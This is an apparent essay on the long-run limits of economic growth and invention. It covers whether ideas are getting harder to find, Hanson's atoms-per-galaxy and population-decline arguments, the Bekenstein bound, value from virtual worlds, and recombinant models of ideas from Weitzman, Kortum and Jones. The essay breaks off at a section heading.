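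*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation. Growth can stay steady if the number of researchers rises fast enough, as it did for chips. If the number stopped rising, growth would slow without stopping, as in the knowledge equation when φ is below 1. In that case, if research kept getting harder in step with chip density, at the pace seen so far, the growth rate would halve in about 15 years and take another 29 years to halve again. We would see research productivity fall near a ceiling, but also if there were no ceiling and each step were harder than the last.

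*The Innovation Paradox* (Sarica and Luo, 2024) counts new concepts by recording when each of about 4 million technical terms first appeared in the titles and abstracts of all American utility patents from 1976 to 2017. Between 1981 and 2016, the total number of concepts grew linearly. Inventors added about the same number each year even though they filed many more patents, so the average number of new concepts per patent fell from 2.15 to 0.54. If inventors create new concepts by combining old ones, the total should have grown exponentially, because a larger stock should produce new concepts faster.

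The new concepts were also less original. Sarica and Luo used a language model that places terms close together when they appear in similar contexts. By this measure, new concepts became 31 per cent more similar to existing ones, and the information each one added fell by 21 per cent. They suggest that inventors now have too much to learn before they can add anything, and that AI could reduce that burden.

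A straight line means that new concepts have appeared at a steady rate. The finding on originality is weaker, because the measure depends more on an invention's vocabulary than on its consequences. Sarica and Luo give "deep learning" as an example of a term that added little because it was so close to "neural network" and "machine learning". Yet deep learning is the technique behind the AI that Modis counts as one of the fourteen greatest milestones in human history. Patents also leave out much software. Sarica and Luo acknowledge that the performance of computing and energy technologies grew exponentially while the number of concepts grew in a straight line, so capabilities can improve quickly with few new ideas.

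### Slowing down with plenty left to invent

Invention could slow because there are fewer people to do it. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which has recently doubled about every 24 years. He expects low fertility to make population peak in about 30 years, and the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then "grind to a halt" until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

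Hanson's estimate of how much innovation comes first rests on a short calculation. An economy that keeps halving produces only a finite amount, however long it lasts. He asked how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce the same amount. If D is the doubling time of the growing economy and H is the halving time of the shrinking one, the answer is

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

A fertility rate of about 1.5 children per woman halves the population every 60 years. With D at 24 and H, the halving time, at 60, T is 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The total is 58 if the halving time is 30 years and 92 if it is 120. These totals are amounts of innovation, not calendar years, and the later part would be spread over centuries.

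The date of the peak matters as much as the speed of the decline. If population grows for another 60 years, as the United Nations projects, the same formula gives about 103 years' worth of innovation. A commenter on the post objected that innovation had driven population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from far fewer people. Hanson doubts that policy can do much, since governments and firms have long tried with little success. He allows that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people, if it comes before the decline has gone too far.

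Modis cites Hanson in support of his own curve but makes a stronger claim. Hanson links a falling population to falling innovation, whereas Modis links a fall in population growth to falling innovation about 25 years later, since babies need that long to grow up and contribute. He calculates that population growth peaked in 1997, so complexity should be peaking about now. But a population that grows more slowly is still growing, and in Kremer's model it produces more ideas every year.

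In Hanson's scenario, technology stalls within a few generations no matter how much is left to discover. Like Dickerson's observer in 5000 BC, someone living during the pause could easily mistake it for the end of invention. If fertility recovered, the economy and the rate of innovation could climb again, perhaps past their old peaks.

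## How long could growth continue under known physics?

Hanson's forecast of a long pause in innovation depends on birth rates, which could recover. In an earlier calculation, he assumed no such pause and estimated how long an economy could keep growing using all the matter within its reach. At recent growth rates, it could do so for less than 10,000 years, which is shorter than the time since people began farming.

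### Counting atoms

Hanson (2009), in *Limits To Growth*, assumed that the world economy doubles about every 15 years. At that rate, it would double 667 times in ten thousand years, growing by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms. Even if people used every atom in the galaxy, each would have to support 10¹³⁰ economies the size of today's. With the ten billion people Hanson assumed, that means 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom at today's standard of living, one person per atom living 10¹⁴⁰ times better, or some mix of the two.

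Fifteen years is a short doubling time, and Hanson's later work on innovation uses 24. At that rate, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁵ in 10,000 years, and each atom would still have to support 10⁵⁵ times today's economy. Much slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky defended a gentler version from his earlier essay *This Can't Go On*. He assumed growth of 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, which would multiply the economy by about 3 × 10⁷⁰, or three of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

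Even a large error in the atom count would not change the answer much. At 2 per cent a year an economy grows tenfold every 116 years, so a thousandfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by only about 350 years. The estimate may be too high. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the mass of the galaxy and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion Suns, but only about 6.5 per cent of that is ordinary matter. Counting only ordinary matter leaves about 10⁶⁸ atoms and makes the date a little over two centuries earlier.

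Energy use and computing would reach limits sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) collects several physicists' estimates and adds one based on Hanson's figures.

| What grows | Pace | Limit | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of a one-kilogram computer | Doubles every 2 years | The most that physics allows | 250 |
| Computing power of a whole civilisation | Doubles every 2 years | Everything it could reach at the speed of light | 600 |
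| Energy use | 2.3% a year | Solar panels covering all of Earth, oceans included | 400 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The Sun's entire output | 1,350 |
| Energy use | 2.3% a year | The output of every star in the galaxy | 2,500 |
| World economy | Doubles every 15 years | One person at today's living standard per atom | 3,000 |

Nuclear fusion could not sustain such growth for long, because after about 1,400 years any energy source would have to produce more power than the Sun. But an economy may keep growing after its energy use stops rising if people learn to get more value from each unit of energy. We therefore can't infer from the energy and computing dates when economic growth has to stop.

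### What the speed of light allows

Growth could not continue for as long as any of these dates imply. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could collect the light of all its stars in 2,500 years, or use all its atoms in 8,200.

Suppose that people leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years they have reached everything inside a sphere of radius ct. If matter is spread evenly, with density ρ (rho), the amount within reach is

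M = (4π/3)ρc³t³

Doubling the time multiplies the matter by eight, but the annual growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began, so it falls every year. It is 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand. Even at the speed of light, settlers could increase their stock of matter by at least 2 per cent a year for only the first 150 years. Any growth beyond that would have to come from using matter better.

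Matter is spread unevenly. After filling the Milky Way and its small satellite galaxies, settlers would find very little until they reached Andromeda, more than two million light years away. On the largest scales, the accelerating expansion of the universe carries most galaxies away too fast for anyone to reach them, so even cubic growth eventually ends. The supply of usable energy also eventually runs out.

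Sandberg and Manheim tested how much growth could gain from using matter better. They treated humanity's present and future output, assuming it stayed at today's level, as an investment and calculated the yearly return the galaxy could yield on it over 100,000 years. Turning all the galaxy's mass into human beings immediately would make about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people. If each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year, the return would average 0.08 per cent. If each produced as much as the whole world does now, it would be 0.1 per cent. Even if each produced a googol dollars' worth a year (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), it would be only 0.3 per cent.

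### What the Bekenstein bound limits

Atoms may be the wrong thing to count, since a civilisation could store and process information in light or in something nobody has thought of yet. A more general limit comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who proposed it in 1981 to protect the second law of thermodynamics from a possible violation involving black holes. For a region of radius R containing energy E, the information I that it can hold, in bits, satisfies

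I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and E includes the energy locked up in mass. Roughly speaking, storing more information in a fixed space requires finer detail, and finer detail takes more energy. Enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole.

The Bekenstein bound limits the information the Milky Way could hold to around 10¹⁰⁶ bits. The best storage that Sandberg and Manheim could describe using ordinary atoms is a diamond in which each carbon atom records one bit by being one of two isotopes. If it used all the galaxy's ordinary matter, it would hold about 10⁶⁷ bits. The bound allows nearly 40 further tenfold increases, but growth of 2 per cent a year would use them up in about 4,600 years.

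The terms of Bekenstein's original bound were ambiguous, and Horacio Casini proved a precise version only in 2008, by comparing a region containing matter with the same region of empty space. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) call the popular reading, that the bound limits every kind of information, folklore rather than established fact. They modelled a sender who can see all of space and an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. The bound held for ordinary bits and for qubits, their quantum counterparts, but not for zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether a state matches a given one. When they restricted the sender as well as the receiver, the bound held for zero-bits too. A civilisation confined to one galaxy has to both write and read its information there, so zero-bits probably wouldn't let it exceed the bound.

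Even if the number of bits is limited, value could grow faster than that number. Each extra bit doubles the number of states a memory can be in, so when the number of bits grows as the cube of time, the number of possible states grows faster than exponentially. Sandberg and Manheim concede that, if value depends on which state the world is in, the largest value that matter can represent could grow exponentially for a while before reaching its limit. They doubt that anyone would care about value consisting only of very large stored numbers. But their cubic limit on growth depends on value rising roughly in proportion to matter, an assumption the economist Bryan Caplan had already challenged.

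### Value without matter

In a 2009 post on the blog Econlib, Caplan said he was baffled by all the talk of atoms. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote. He expected working virtual reality within a century, and saw no reason why an economy could not then grow by 1 per cent, or 10 per cent, for ever inside simulations. He argued that everyone could rule a simulated universe, even though we can't all rule the real one. He thought this would not take a prohibitive amount of computing, since few people would care whether their simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level.

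The way national accounts measure growth supports Caplan more than he claimed. Statisticians calculate real GDP indirectly, by comparing each year's quantities with the previous year's at one set of prices and then multiplying the yearly growth rates together. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) showed that real GDP measured this way can grow exponentially forever even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially. The model requires a steady trickle of new goods, each good's price to fall relative to newer goods as it ages, and a limit on how much people spend on very old goods.

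Suppose that half of all spending always goes on recent goods, whose output rises by 4 per cent a year, and half on older goods, whose output no longer grows. Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, so they record growth of 2 per cent. A generation later the recent goods are old, new ones have replaced them, and recorded growth is still 2 per cent. After 8,200 years official GDP would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times higher, even though no good's output had grown for longer than a generation and inventors had added only the same small number of new goods each year. Sarica and Luo found that patent concepts have also accumulated by about the same number each year.

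So the atoms calculation puts no limit on GDP as statisticians measure it. Hanson takes a 10²⁰⁰-fold rise to mean 10²⁰⁰ times as many people, or lives that many times better, but a chained index does not justify that reading. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives an example in which growth and welfare move in opposite directions. An economy produces only food, and its output rises by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply rises by 1 per cent a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they also have music. Because they already have plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls towards 1 per cent.

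Karnofsky avoided this difficulty by defining his 2 per cent as "really real growth", meaning 2 per cent more each year of whatever makes today's output valuable. That is the claim worth testing, and Caplan's virtual worlds are meant to provide this kind of growth.

### Hanson's dice

Hanson replied by asking how good a life would have to be to count as 10¹⁴⁰ times better. He imagined someone with a subsistence income, which we can call 1. This person's satisfaction rises with the square root of income, so four times the income is only twice as good, which makes them averse to risk.

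This person can have today's average world income for certain. Hanson put that at 20 times subsistence, which is worth √20, or about 4.5. Or the person can roll some ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, the person's income rises to 10¹⁴⁰, which is worth 10⁷⁰. Otherwise it stays at 1.

With 69 dice, the chance of winning is 1 in 10⁶⁹. The prize adds 10⁷⁰ / 10⁶⁹ = 10 to the expected satisfaction, and the near-certainty of staying poor adds 1. The total of 11 is more than the 4.5 from a sure escape from poverty, so the person should roll. With 70 dice the total is only 2, so the person should refuse. Someone more cautious, whose satisfaction rises with the fourth root of income, should still roll 34 dice (Hanson says 35).

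Hanson could not believe that any experience would be worth such odds to creatures like us. He argued that games and films already provide much of what virtual reality would add, and that better graphics and stories would not improve life by anything close to the required factor. He conceded that someone might design creatures capable of such ecstasy.

This result depends heavily on the choice of the square root. Economists often assume instead that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. On that assumption the person would roll two dice but not three, because the enormous income is only about 108 times as great an improvement on subsistence as today's average. A life that good isn't absurd. But at 2 per cent growth a year, income takes 116 years to rise tenfold, and each tenfold rise adds only the same modest amount of satisfaction.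 So if Caplan uses the logarithm to avoid impossible bliss, he can't also claim that exponential income growth makes life exponentially better.

In a second post on Econlib (2009), Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and one superb virtual reality machine. Inside the machine, whatever the person thinks happens. Caplan asked why, if the person finds this a good substitute for reality, we shouldn't call his standard of living infinitely greater than ours. A reader, Jordan Amdahl, pointed out that infinitely many wishes need not give infinite satisfaction. If each wish is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth only twice as much as the first. Hanson asked whether this person would give up half his ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or for an arbitrarily small part of his life spent doing so. If he would not, the machine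 is worth only a finite amount to him.

Gains can be infinite when measured in money. Horii asks whether you would agree to live 200 years ago with as large a budget as you liked. People who would refuse at any price have, on this measure, gained infinitely since then. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection for which no effective drug existed. The gain is infinite because extra money could no longer buy anything useful, so it doesn't require anyone today to feel infinitely happy. This is a good reason to care about new goods, but it doesn't show that a fixed amount of matter can give people unlimited satisfaction.

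### Larger minds and better experiences

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different difficulty in a comment on Hanson's post. If a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states, one of them must be the best, but we can't infer from this how good it is, or how quickly the best state improves as the region grows. William Kiely later suggested that a digital mind using a million times as much computation as another might have far more than a million times as much welfare.

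Nobody knows whether welfare would rise faster than the size of a mind, but we can work out how much it would help. A human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, so a single mind made from the whole galaxy would be about 10⁴² times larger. If welfare rose in proportion to size, that mind would be worth 10⁴² people. If it rose with the square of size, the mind would be worth 10⁸⁴ people, and the difference would allow about 4,900 more years of growth at 2 per cent. If the matter within reach grew as the cube of time, value under the square rule would grow as the sixth power of time, which is still eventually slower than exponential growth. For exponential growth to continue indefinitely, welfare would have to rise exponentially with the size of the mind, and the matter within reach would have to keep increasing.

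Ord also suggested that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a value can guide a choice only if something physical represents it and compares it with other values, and a finite universe has room for only finitely many comparisons. Their argument works for value that people can act on, but someone who thinks an experience can be infinitely good even if nobody could ever rank it has no reason to accept it.

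Karnofsky made the strongest case for the opposing view by describing how output could reach several world economies per atom. Suppose people discover an experience that the market values at 10⁸⁵ of today's dollars. World output is about 10¹⁴ dollars a year, so one person having this experience once would be enough to reach that level. All the value would lie in what happens to that person's body, so no single atom would have to contain an economy.

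He wrote that, at such a price, a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having the experience would be worth a year of the whole world's output. Someone who didn't mind risk would gladly accept almost certain death for that chance. If the galaxy had one person for every atom and they all took the bet, they would probably all die without any of them having the experience.

Karnofsky also calculated how long growth would take to reach a deliberately generous total. He supposed that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that every second of a "perfect year" was equally good, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having such a year. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, having counted ten times too many seconds in a year, but a tenfold error makes little difference here, as with the number of atoms.)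 After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom would need to be a person having a year about 20 billion times as valuable as the perfect one.

He accepted that none of this proves such growth impossible, but he doubted that it would be steady. People who could make experiences that valuable would presumably understand very well what they valued and how to arrange matter to produce it, and would use that knowledge to get close to the limit quickly. It would be strange if they instead improved things by exactly 2 per cent a year for thousands of years. The only positive reason to expect that is the existing trend, which is a couple of centuries old.

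### A ceiling on growth, not on invention

If the economy can become at most B times as valuable as it is today, growth at a constant rate r can last no longer than

T = log B / log(1 + r)

Because B appears only inside a logarithm, even very large disagreements about the ceiling have a limited effect on the date. If each atom could support 10¹⁰⁰⁰ economies like ours, growth of 2 per cent a year would still have to end within about 124,000 years, less than half the time our species has existed. Caplan can avoid this conclusion only by denying that value per atom has any ceiling, and neither a virtual world nor a god inside one gives much reason to deny it. The height of the ceiling remains uncertain because Hanson and Karnofsky both rely on intuitions about how good an experience could be, and those intuitions come from people who have had only human experiences.

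The formula does not cover how many different things people can invent. In Horii's model, inventors add a constant number of goods each year, so the percentage increase in variety falls towards zero while invention continues at the same pace. An economy of fixed total value could also keep inventing by dropping an old good whenever it adopted a new one. The galaxy's 10¹⁰⁶ bits have 2 to the power of 10¹⁰⁶ possible states, so a civilisation that tried one new arrangement a second would not get through them before the last stars went out. Most of those arrangements would be useless, and we can't work out how many would be worth having by counting atoms.

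## Is the supply of useful inventions finite?

Whether inventions will run out depends on how many designs are possible, how many of those are useful, and how many of the useful ones people can find at a cost worth paying. The number of possible designs is finite but far too large to search. Nobody knows how many are useful. People could stop inventing because the search costs more than it earns, even if there were no limit to how good inventions could get.

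### Counting recipes

The economist Paul Romer, who shared a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on ideas and growth, compares inventions to recipes. Ingredients are limited, but people can get more value from them by combining them in better ways. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, he counts the possible recipes that mix four of the roughly 100 elements. He finds 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 ways to pick the elements, or about 94 million. If each amount is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the smallest is always 1, each choice allows about 3,500 sets of proportions. That makes 330 billion recipes, and laboratories testing 1,000 a day would need nearly a million years to try them all.

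Romer's total is 24 times too high because he counts each set of four elements once for every order in which it could be listed. The correct figure is about 13.5 billion recipes, which would take 37,000 years to try. Romer makes the same mistake in an updated version of the argument, in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, where he says that mixtures of 10 elements outnumber the seconds since the Big Bang. That is true only if order counts, and otherwise it takes mixtures of up to 16 elements to exceed that number.

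His conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. Chemists can also vary the temperature and pressure, use finer proportions, and build ordered structures such as proteins. And in many recipes the order does matter. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, considers a process with 20 steps, such as assembling a computer chip. The steps can go in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and trying one every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that 266 ideas, each of which can be used or left out, give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, the US patent system sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses.

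The Bekenstein bound implies that only a finite number of designs fit into a finite region, but it is harder to say how many of them are useful. The economist George Akerlof reportedly responded to one count of possible designs by asking, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream?", suggesting that most would not be worth making.

Romer would reply with the example of a milk cow, which he describes as a chemical refinery smaller than a car that finds its own raw materials, keeps itself at the right temperature, repairs itself, builds its own replacements and turns grass into something people want to drink. Evolution produced the cow by trial and error along a single path, so Romer infers that an unimaginably large number of valuable structures must still be undiscovered.

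The cow shows that some valuable designs are far beyond anything people would have guessed, but we can't tell from one success how common such designs are. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the cow, and every one of its ancestors had to survive and breed, so the cow is not a random pick from all possible arrangements of atoms. Evolution might never produce an equally valuable design that has no workable intermediate steps.

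### When there are too many ideas to test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared invention to the work of an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plant varieties to breed new ones. Inventors combine two existing ideas, and if the combination works, it becomes a new idea that they can combine with others. After Edison had a working light bulb, other people could invent desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

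Clancy's essay illustrates the process with numbers. Suppose that people start with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and that 1 per cent of the pairs work. Testing them all adds 49 ideas, which creates about 6,000 new pairs to test in the next round. The stock of ideas grows fairly gently for several rounds and then explodes, going from 100 to 149, then to about 210, 320, 600, 1,900 and 17,600.

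But if each pair costs $1 million to test, an economy with the United States' 2020 output of $21 trillion could test at most 21 million pairs a year. The stock of 1,900 ideas creates about 1.6 million new pairs, which would cost less than a tenth of that output to test. The stock of 17,600 creates 153 million, which would cost more than seven times the output.

From then on, the number of additional pairs makes no difference, because progress depends on how much people can spend on testing. Each successful invention raises income, and part of that income pays for more tests, so in the simplest case the economy grows by a constant percentage. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in generating new ideas than in processing them "into usable form".

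In this model, growth is steady only if a constant share of the combinations work. According to Clancy's essay, Weitzman also considered cases where combinations become harder or easier to develop. If they become harder and growth depends heavily enough on ideas, growth can halt. If they become easier, growth can run to infinity. So even with an astronomical number of untested combinations, growth could be steady or explosive, or invention could stop.

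### The best of many tries

Counting the combinations that work also leaves out how well they work. Clancy observes that the light bulb mainly benefited people by being a better source of light than the candle, rather than by giving them a second useful source.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treated each new idea as a random draw from a pool of possible techniques of varying quality. People use only the best technique found so far, so a new idea is useful only if it beats the current best. The long-run outcome then depends on the upper tail of the pool, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as their quality rises.

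Three simple pools of ideas show how much the tail of the quality distribution matters. In the uniform pool, quality is spread evenly between 0 and a ceiling of 1. The exponential pool has no ceiling, but ideas become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of quality. In the Pareto pool, with an exponent of 2, ideas become four times rarer with each doubling of quality, so outstanding ideas are much less scarce than in the exponential pool. The table gives the average quality of the best idea after different numbers of tries.

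| Pool of ideas | A single idea | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a ceiling of 1 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential tail | 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Pareto tail, exponent 2 | 2 | 18 | 177 | 1,772 |

For n tries, the exact averages are n/(n + 1) for the uniform pool and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for the exponential pool. For the Pareto pool the average is close to √(πn).

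With a ceiling, the first 100 tries capture 99 per cent of the possible gain, and all later research can add only the last 1 per cent. With an exponential tail, trying 100 times as many ideas always adds about 4.6 units to the best one. That nearly doubles a best idea of 5.2 but improves one of 9.8 by less than half. With the Pareto tail, trying 100 times as many ideas always makes the best one ten times better.

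New records come equally often in all three pools. If people have tried K ideas, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the next idea beats them all is about 1 in K. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this with daily temperatures in a stable climate, where the chance that today is the hottest of K days is about 1 in K. On average, people break the record about five times in the first 100 tries and about ten times in the first 10,000, whether or not there is a ceiling. A society close to its ceiling would therefore still set new records, but they would be too small to notice.

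Research productivity falls in all three pools, because each further record takes more tries than the last.

### Stopping with better ideas left

Kortum chose the Pareto tail to explain a puzzle in American data. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Over that period, the number of researchers rose steeply while productivity grew at a fairly steady percentage rate. In his account, patents needed more and more researchers because each new invention had to improve on everything before it. If a constant number of patents a year produced constant percentage growth, each patent must on average have been a constant percentage better than the technique it replaced. Kortum explains in an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), that only a Pareto tail gives this result.

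Steady growth in this model also requires ever more researchers. With an exponent of 2, productivity grows half as fast, in percentage terms, as the total number of ideas people have ever tried. If the number of researchers stays constant, that total grows by a smaller percentage every year, so productivity growth slows too.

The cost of finding the next patentable idea keeps rising, while its value depends on how many people will buy the resulting product. In a growing population, the value can keep up with the cost. Kortum says in a footnote that if the population (or its skills) stops growing, the economy reaches a state in which nobody chooses to do research and productivity no longer rises. Invention would then end with infinitely many better techniques still undiscovered, because the Pareto distribution of techniques has no upper limit.

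Real research might not stop so completely, because governments, universities and hobbyists also look for ideas they don't expect to profit from. Still, the model is bleaker than Hanson's forecast. Hanson expects innovation to stall because the population shrinks, but in the model it stalls even if the population only stops growing.

### A cookbook that doubles

Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, was uncomfortable having to assume a Pareto tail. Many familiar distributions, such as the normal distribution that describes people's heights, have much thinner tails. In an example from Clancy's essay, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and it takes about six tries to beat a quality of 1 but more than three million to beat a quality of 5.

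Jones showed that combinations can make up for this. Suppose a cookbook contains every possible recipe from N ingredients, each of which is either in or out. That gives 2ᴺ recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the size of the cookbook. With 10 ingredients there are 1,024 recipes, and if quality has the exponential tail of the earlier table, the best recipe's quality will average about 7.5. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and the average for the best is 14.4. With 40 there are about a trillion, and it is 28.3. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, the quality of the best recipe eventually grows at that rate too.

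The outcome depends on the tail and on how fast the search expands. The next table adds two tails to those in the worked example. The Gompertz tail, which demographers use to describe lifespans, is thinner than the exponential. The lognormal tail, in which the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, is thicker than the exponential.

| Tail | The number of tries grows by a constant percentage | The number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage, and people judge every recipe |
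|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Quality closes in on the ceiling | Quality closes in on the ceiling much sooner |
| Gompertz | Percentage growth falls towards zero | Quality rises in equal steps, so percentage growth falls towards zero |
| Normal or exponential | Percentage growth falls towards zero | Steady exponential growth |
| Lognormal | Percentage growth falls towards zero | Percentage growth keeps rising |
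| Pareto | Steady exponential growth | Percentage growth keeps rising |

Weitzman and Jones disagree about whether people can judge that many recipes. Adding the 41st ingredient creates about 1.1 trillion new recipes, and testing them all yields, on average, 0.7 improvements on the best recipe so far. If each test used up real resources, people couldn't keep testing every new recipe for long. Clancy notes that growth in Jones's model would then slow, since resources grow exponentially at best and the number of necessary tests grows much faster.

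Jones replies that people can reject a bad combination, such as chicken ice cream, without making it. Similarly, chess grandmasters often find the best move among a vast number of possible lines of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Only the promising ones need expensive development. In the simplest version of Jones's model, the number of real improvements per researcher stays constant.

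Chess is a favourable example, though, because its pieces and rules stay the same, so players can spend a lifetime learning which patterns matter. A new material or enzyme may interact with existing technologies in ways nobody has seen before. Clancy's essay describes a model by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues in which researchers become worse at sorting through combinations as the number grows, and progress slows but never quite stops.

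Jones also assumes that the quality of each recipe is independent of the others. In practice, recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar quality. This could help inventors, who can try variations on recipes that already work. It would also mean a trillion recipes contain far fewer than a trillion independent chances of a breakthrough.

### What the records show about the tail

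Patenting has risen since Kortum wrote. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted about 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them with American inventors. Jones argues that in Kortum's model, such a rise would make economic growth roughly eight times faster, which did not happen. The data fit better with thin tails, where most new ideas are only slightly better than the old ones. People then need ever more new ideas each year to keep productivity growing by the same percentage.

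Changes in patent law may have made patents easier to get, so Jones also looked at other measures. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes. Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970. The number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. But it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, and growth in income per person did not follow these swings. Jones concludes only that the evidence seems more consistent with thin tails.

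Counts of ingredients, by contrast, are evidence against Jones's model, which needs the number of ingredients to grow exponentially. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) found that the number of distinct technology codes in US patents grew linearly until 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially. Sarica and Luo's count of patent concepts also grew linearly. If ingredients accumulate linearly, the number of recipes grows only exponentially, so growth slows if the tail is thin, and steady growth again requires a Pareto tail. Patent codes and technical terms are rough proxies for ingredients, so this doesn't refute Jones, but no simple version of either model fits both sets of counts.

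Drugs offer a cleaner test, because chemists can break a molecule down into functional groups, standard clusters of atoms that determine how it behaves. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, analysed patented anti-allergic drugs this way. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in new ways and 13 per cent introduced a new group. New groups became rarer over time and recombinations more common. Investors and later inventors also valued drugs with new groups more highly.

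Teng then built a model of competing drug firms and fitted it to these data. In the model, growth continued even as new ingredients became rarer, because firms had more and more known ingredients to combine. When he removed recombination, growth fell by 80 per cent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The data show that an industry can keep producing new drugs with few new ingredients. The forecast of lasting growth is less certain because it assumes that useful combinations will remain plentiful.

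None of this evidence can rule out a ceiling, because it comes from ideas people have already found, and the ceiling would lie beyond them. Suppose quality follows the exponential tail up to 20 and nothing better exists. Without that ceiling, a single idea would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of exceeding 20. After a million tries, the best idea averages 14.4 with or without the ceiling, and there is only about a 1 in 500 chance that the ceiling has made any difference. After a trillion tries, the best idea would average 28.2 without the ceiling, but the ceiling limits it to 20.

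By Ord's reasoning about finite regions of space, every real pool has a best design, so the Pareto and exponential tails can be accurate only up to some level of quality. We usually don't know whether that level is slightly above today's technology or far above it. We do know the limit for a few technologies, such as electric motors, which cannot turn more than 100 per cent of their electricity into motion. The best motors already exceed 95 per cent. Engineers know this limit from physics and could not have found it by studying how quickly motors improved.

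### Inventions that breed inventions

Some researchers leave quality aside and ask how the number of inventions grows if each one makes others possible. The biologist Stuart Kauffman coined the phrase "adjacent possible" for the things that could come next, given what exists now. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, begin with this equation:

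Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + α₁ × (single items) + α₂ × (pairs) + α₃ × (triples) + …

Here Mₜ is the number of different goods and tools at time t. The formula includes the numbers of single items, pairs and triples that people can choose from these. Each α is the chance that one such choice leads to something new in that period, and α is smaller for larger combinations, which are harder to find and test.

To make the process more realistic, Steel and colleagues let inventions arrive one at a time and at random. In their worked example, people start with 10 items. In each unit of time, a single item has about a 1 in 100 chance of inspiring a new one, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a triple has a 1 in a million chance, and so on. With n items, new ones then arrive at an average rate of

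1.01ⁿ − 1

per unit of time. At the start, that is about one invention every ten units. With 1,000 items, it is about 21,000 inventions per unit.

On average, the number of items becomes infinite after about 242 units of time, give or take 12. Growth is slow for most of that period. It takes about 67 units to go from 10 items to 20, and 195 to reach 100. Reaching 1,000 takes another 47 units, and going from 1,000 to infinity takes about 0.005.

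Steel and colleagues see the same pattern in the history of tools. Early human ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago. People had several hundred kinds of tool by the end of the last ice age, thousands in ancient Mesopotamia, and billions of different goods today. These are loose estimates, and many equations produce a long period of slow growth followed by a sharp rise. But the model does show that such a rise needs no special cause, such as a sudden improvement in human intelligence or institutions.

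Things also disappear, as harness shops did after the car arrived. Steel and colleagues proved that if each item vanishes at a constant rate, either the number of items explodes or every item dies out, and the number never settles at a plateau. But this result is weak evidence about whether a plateau is possible in reality, because the model has no ceiling and assumes that testing uses no resources.

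### How inventions become obsolete

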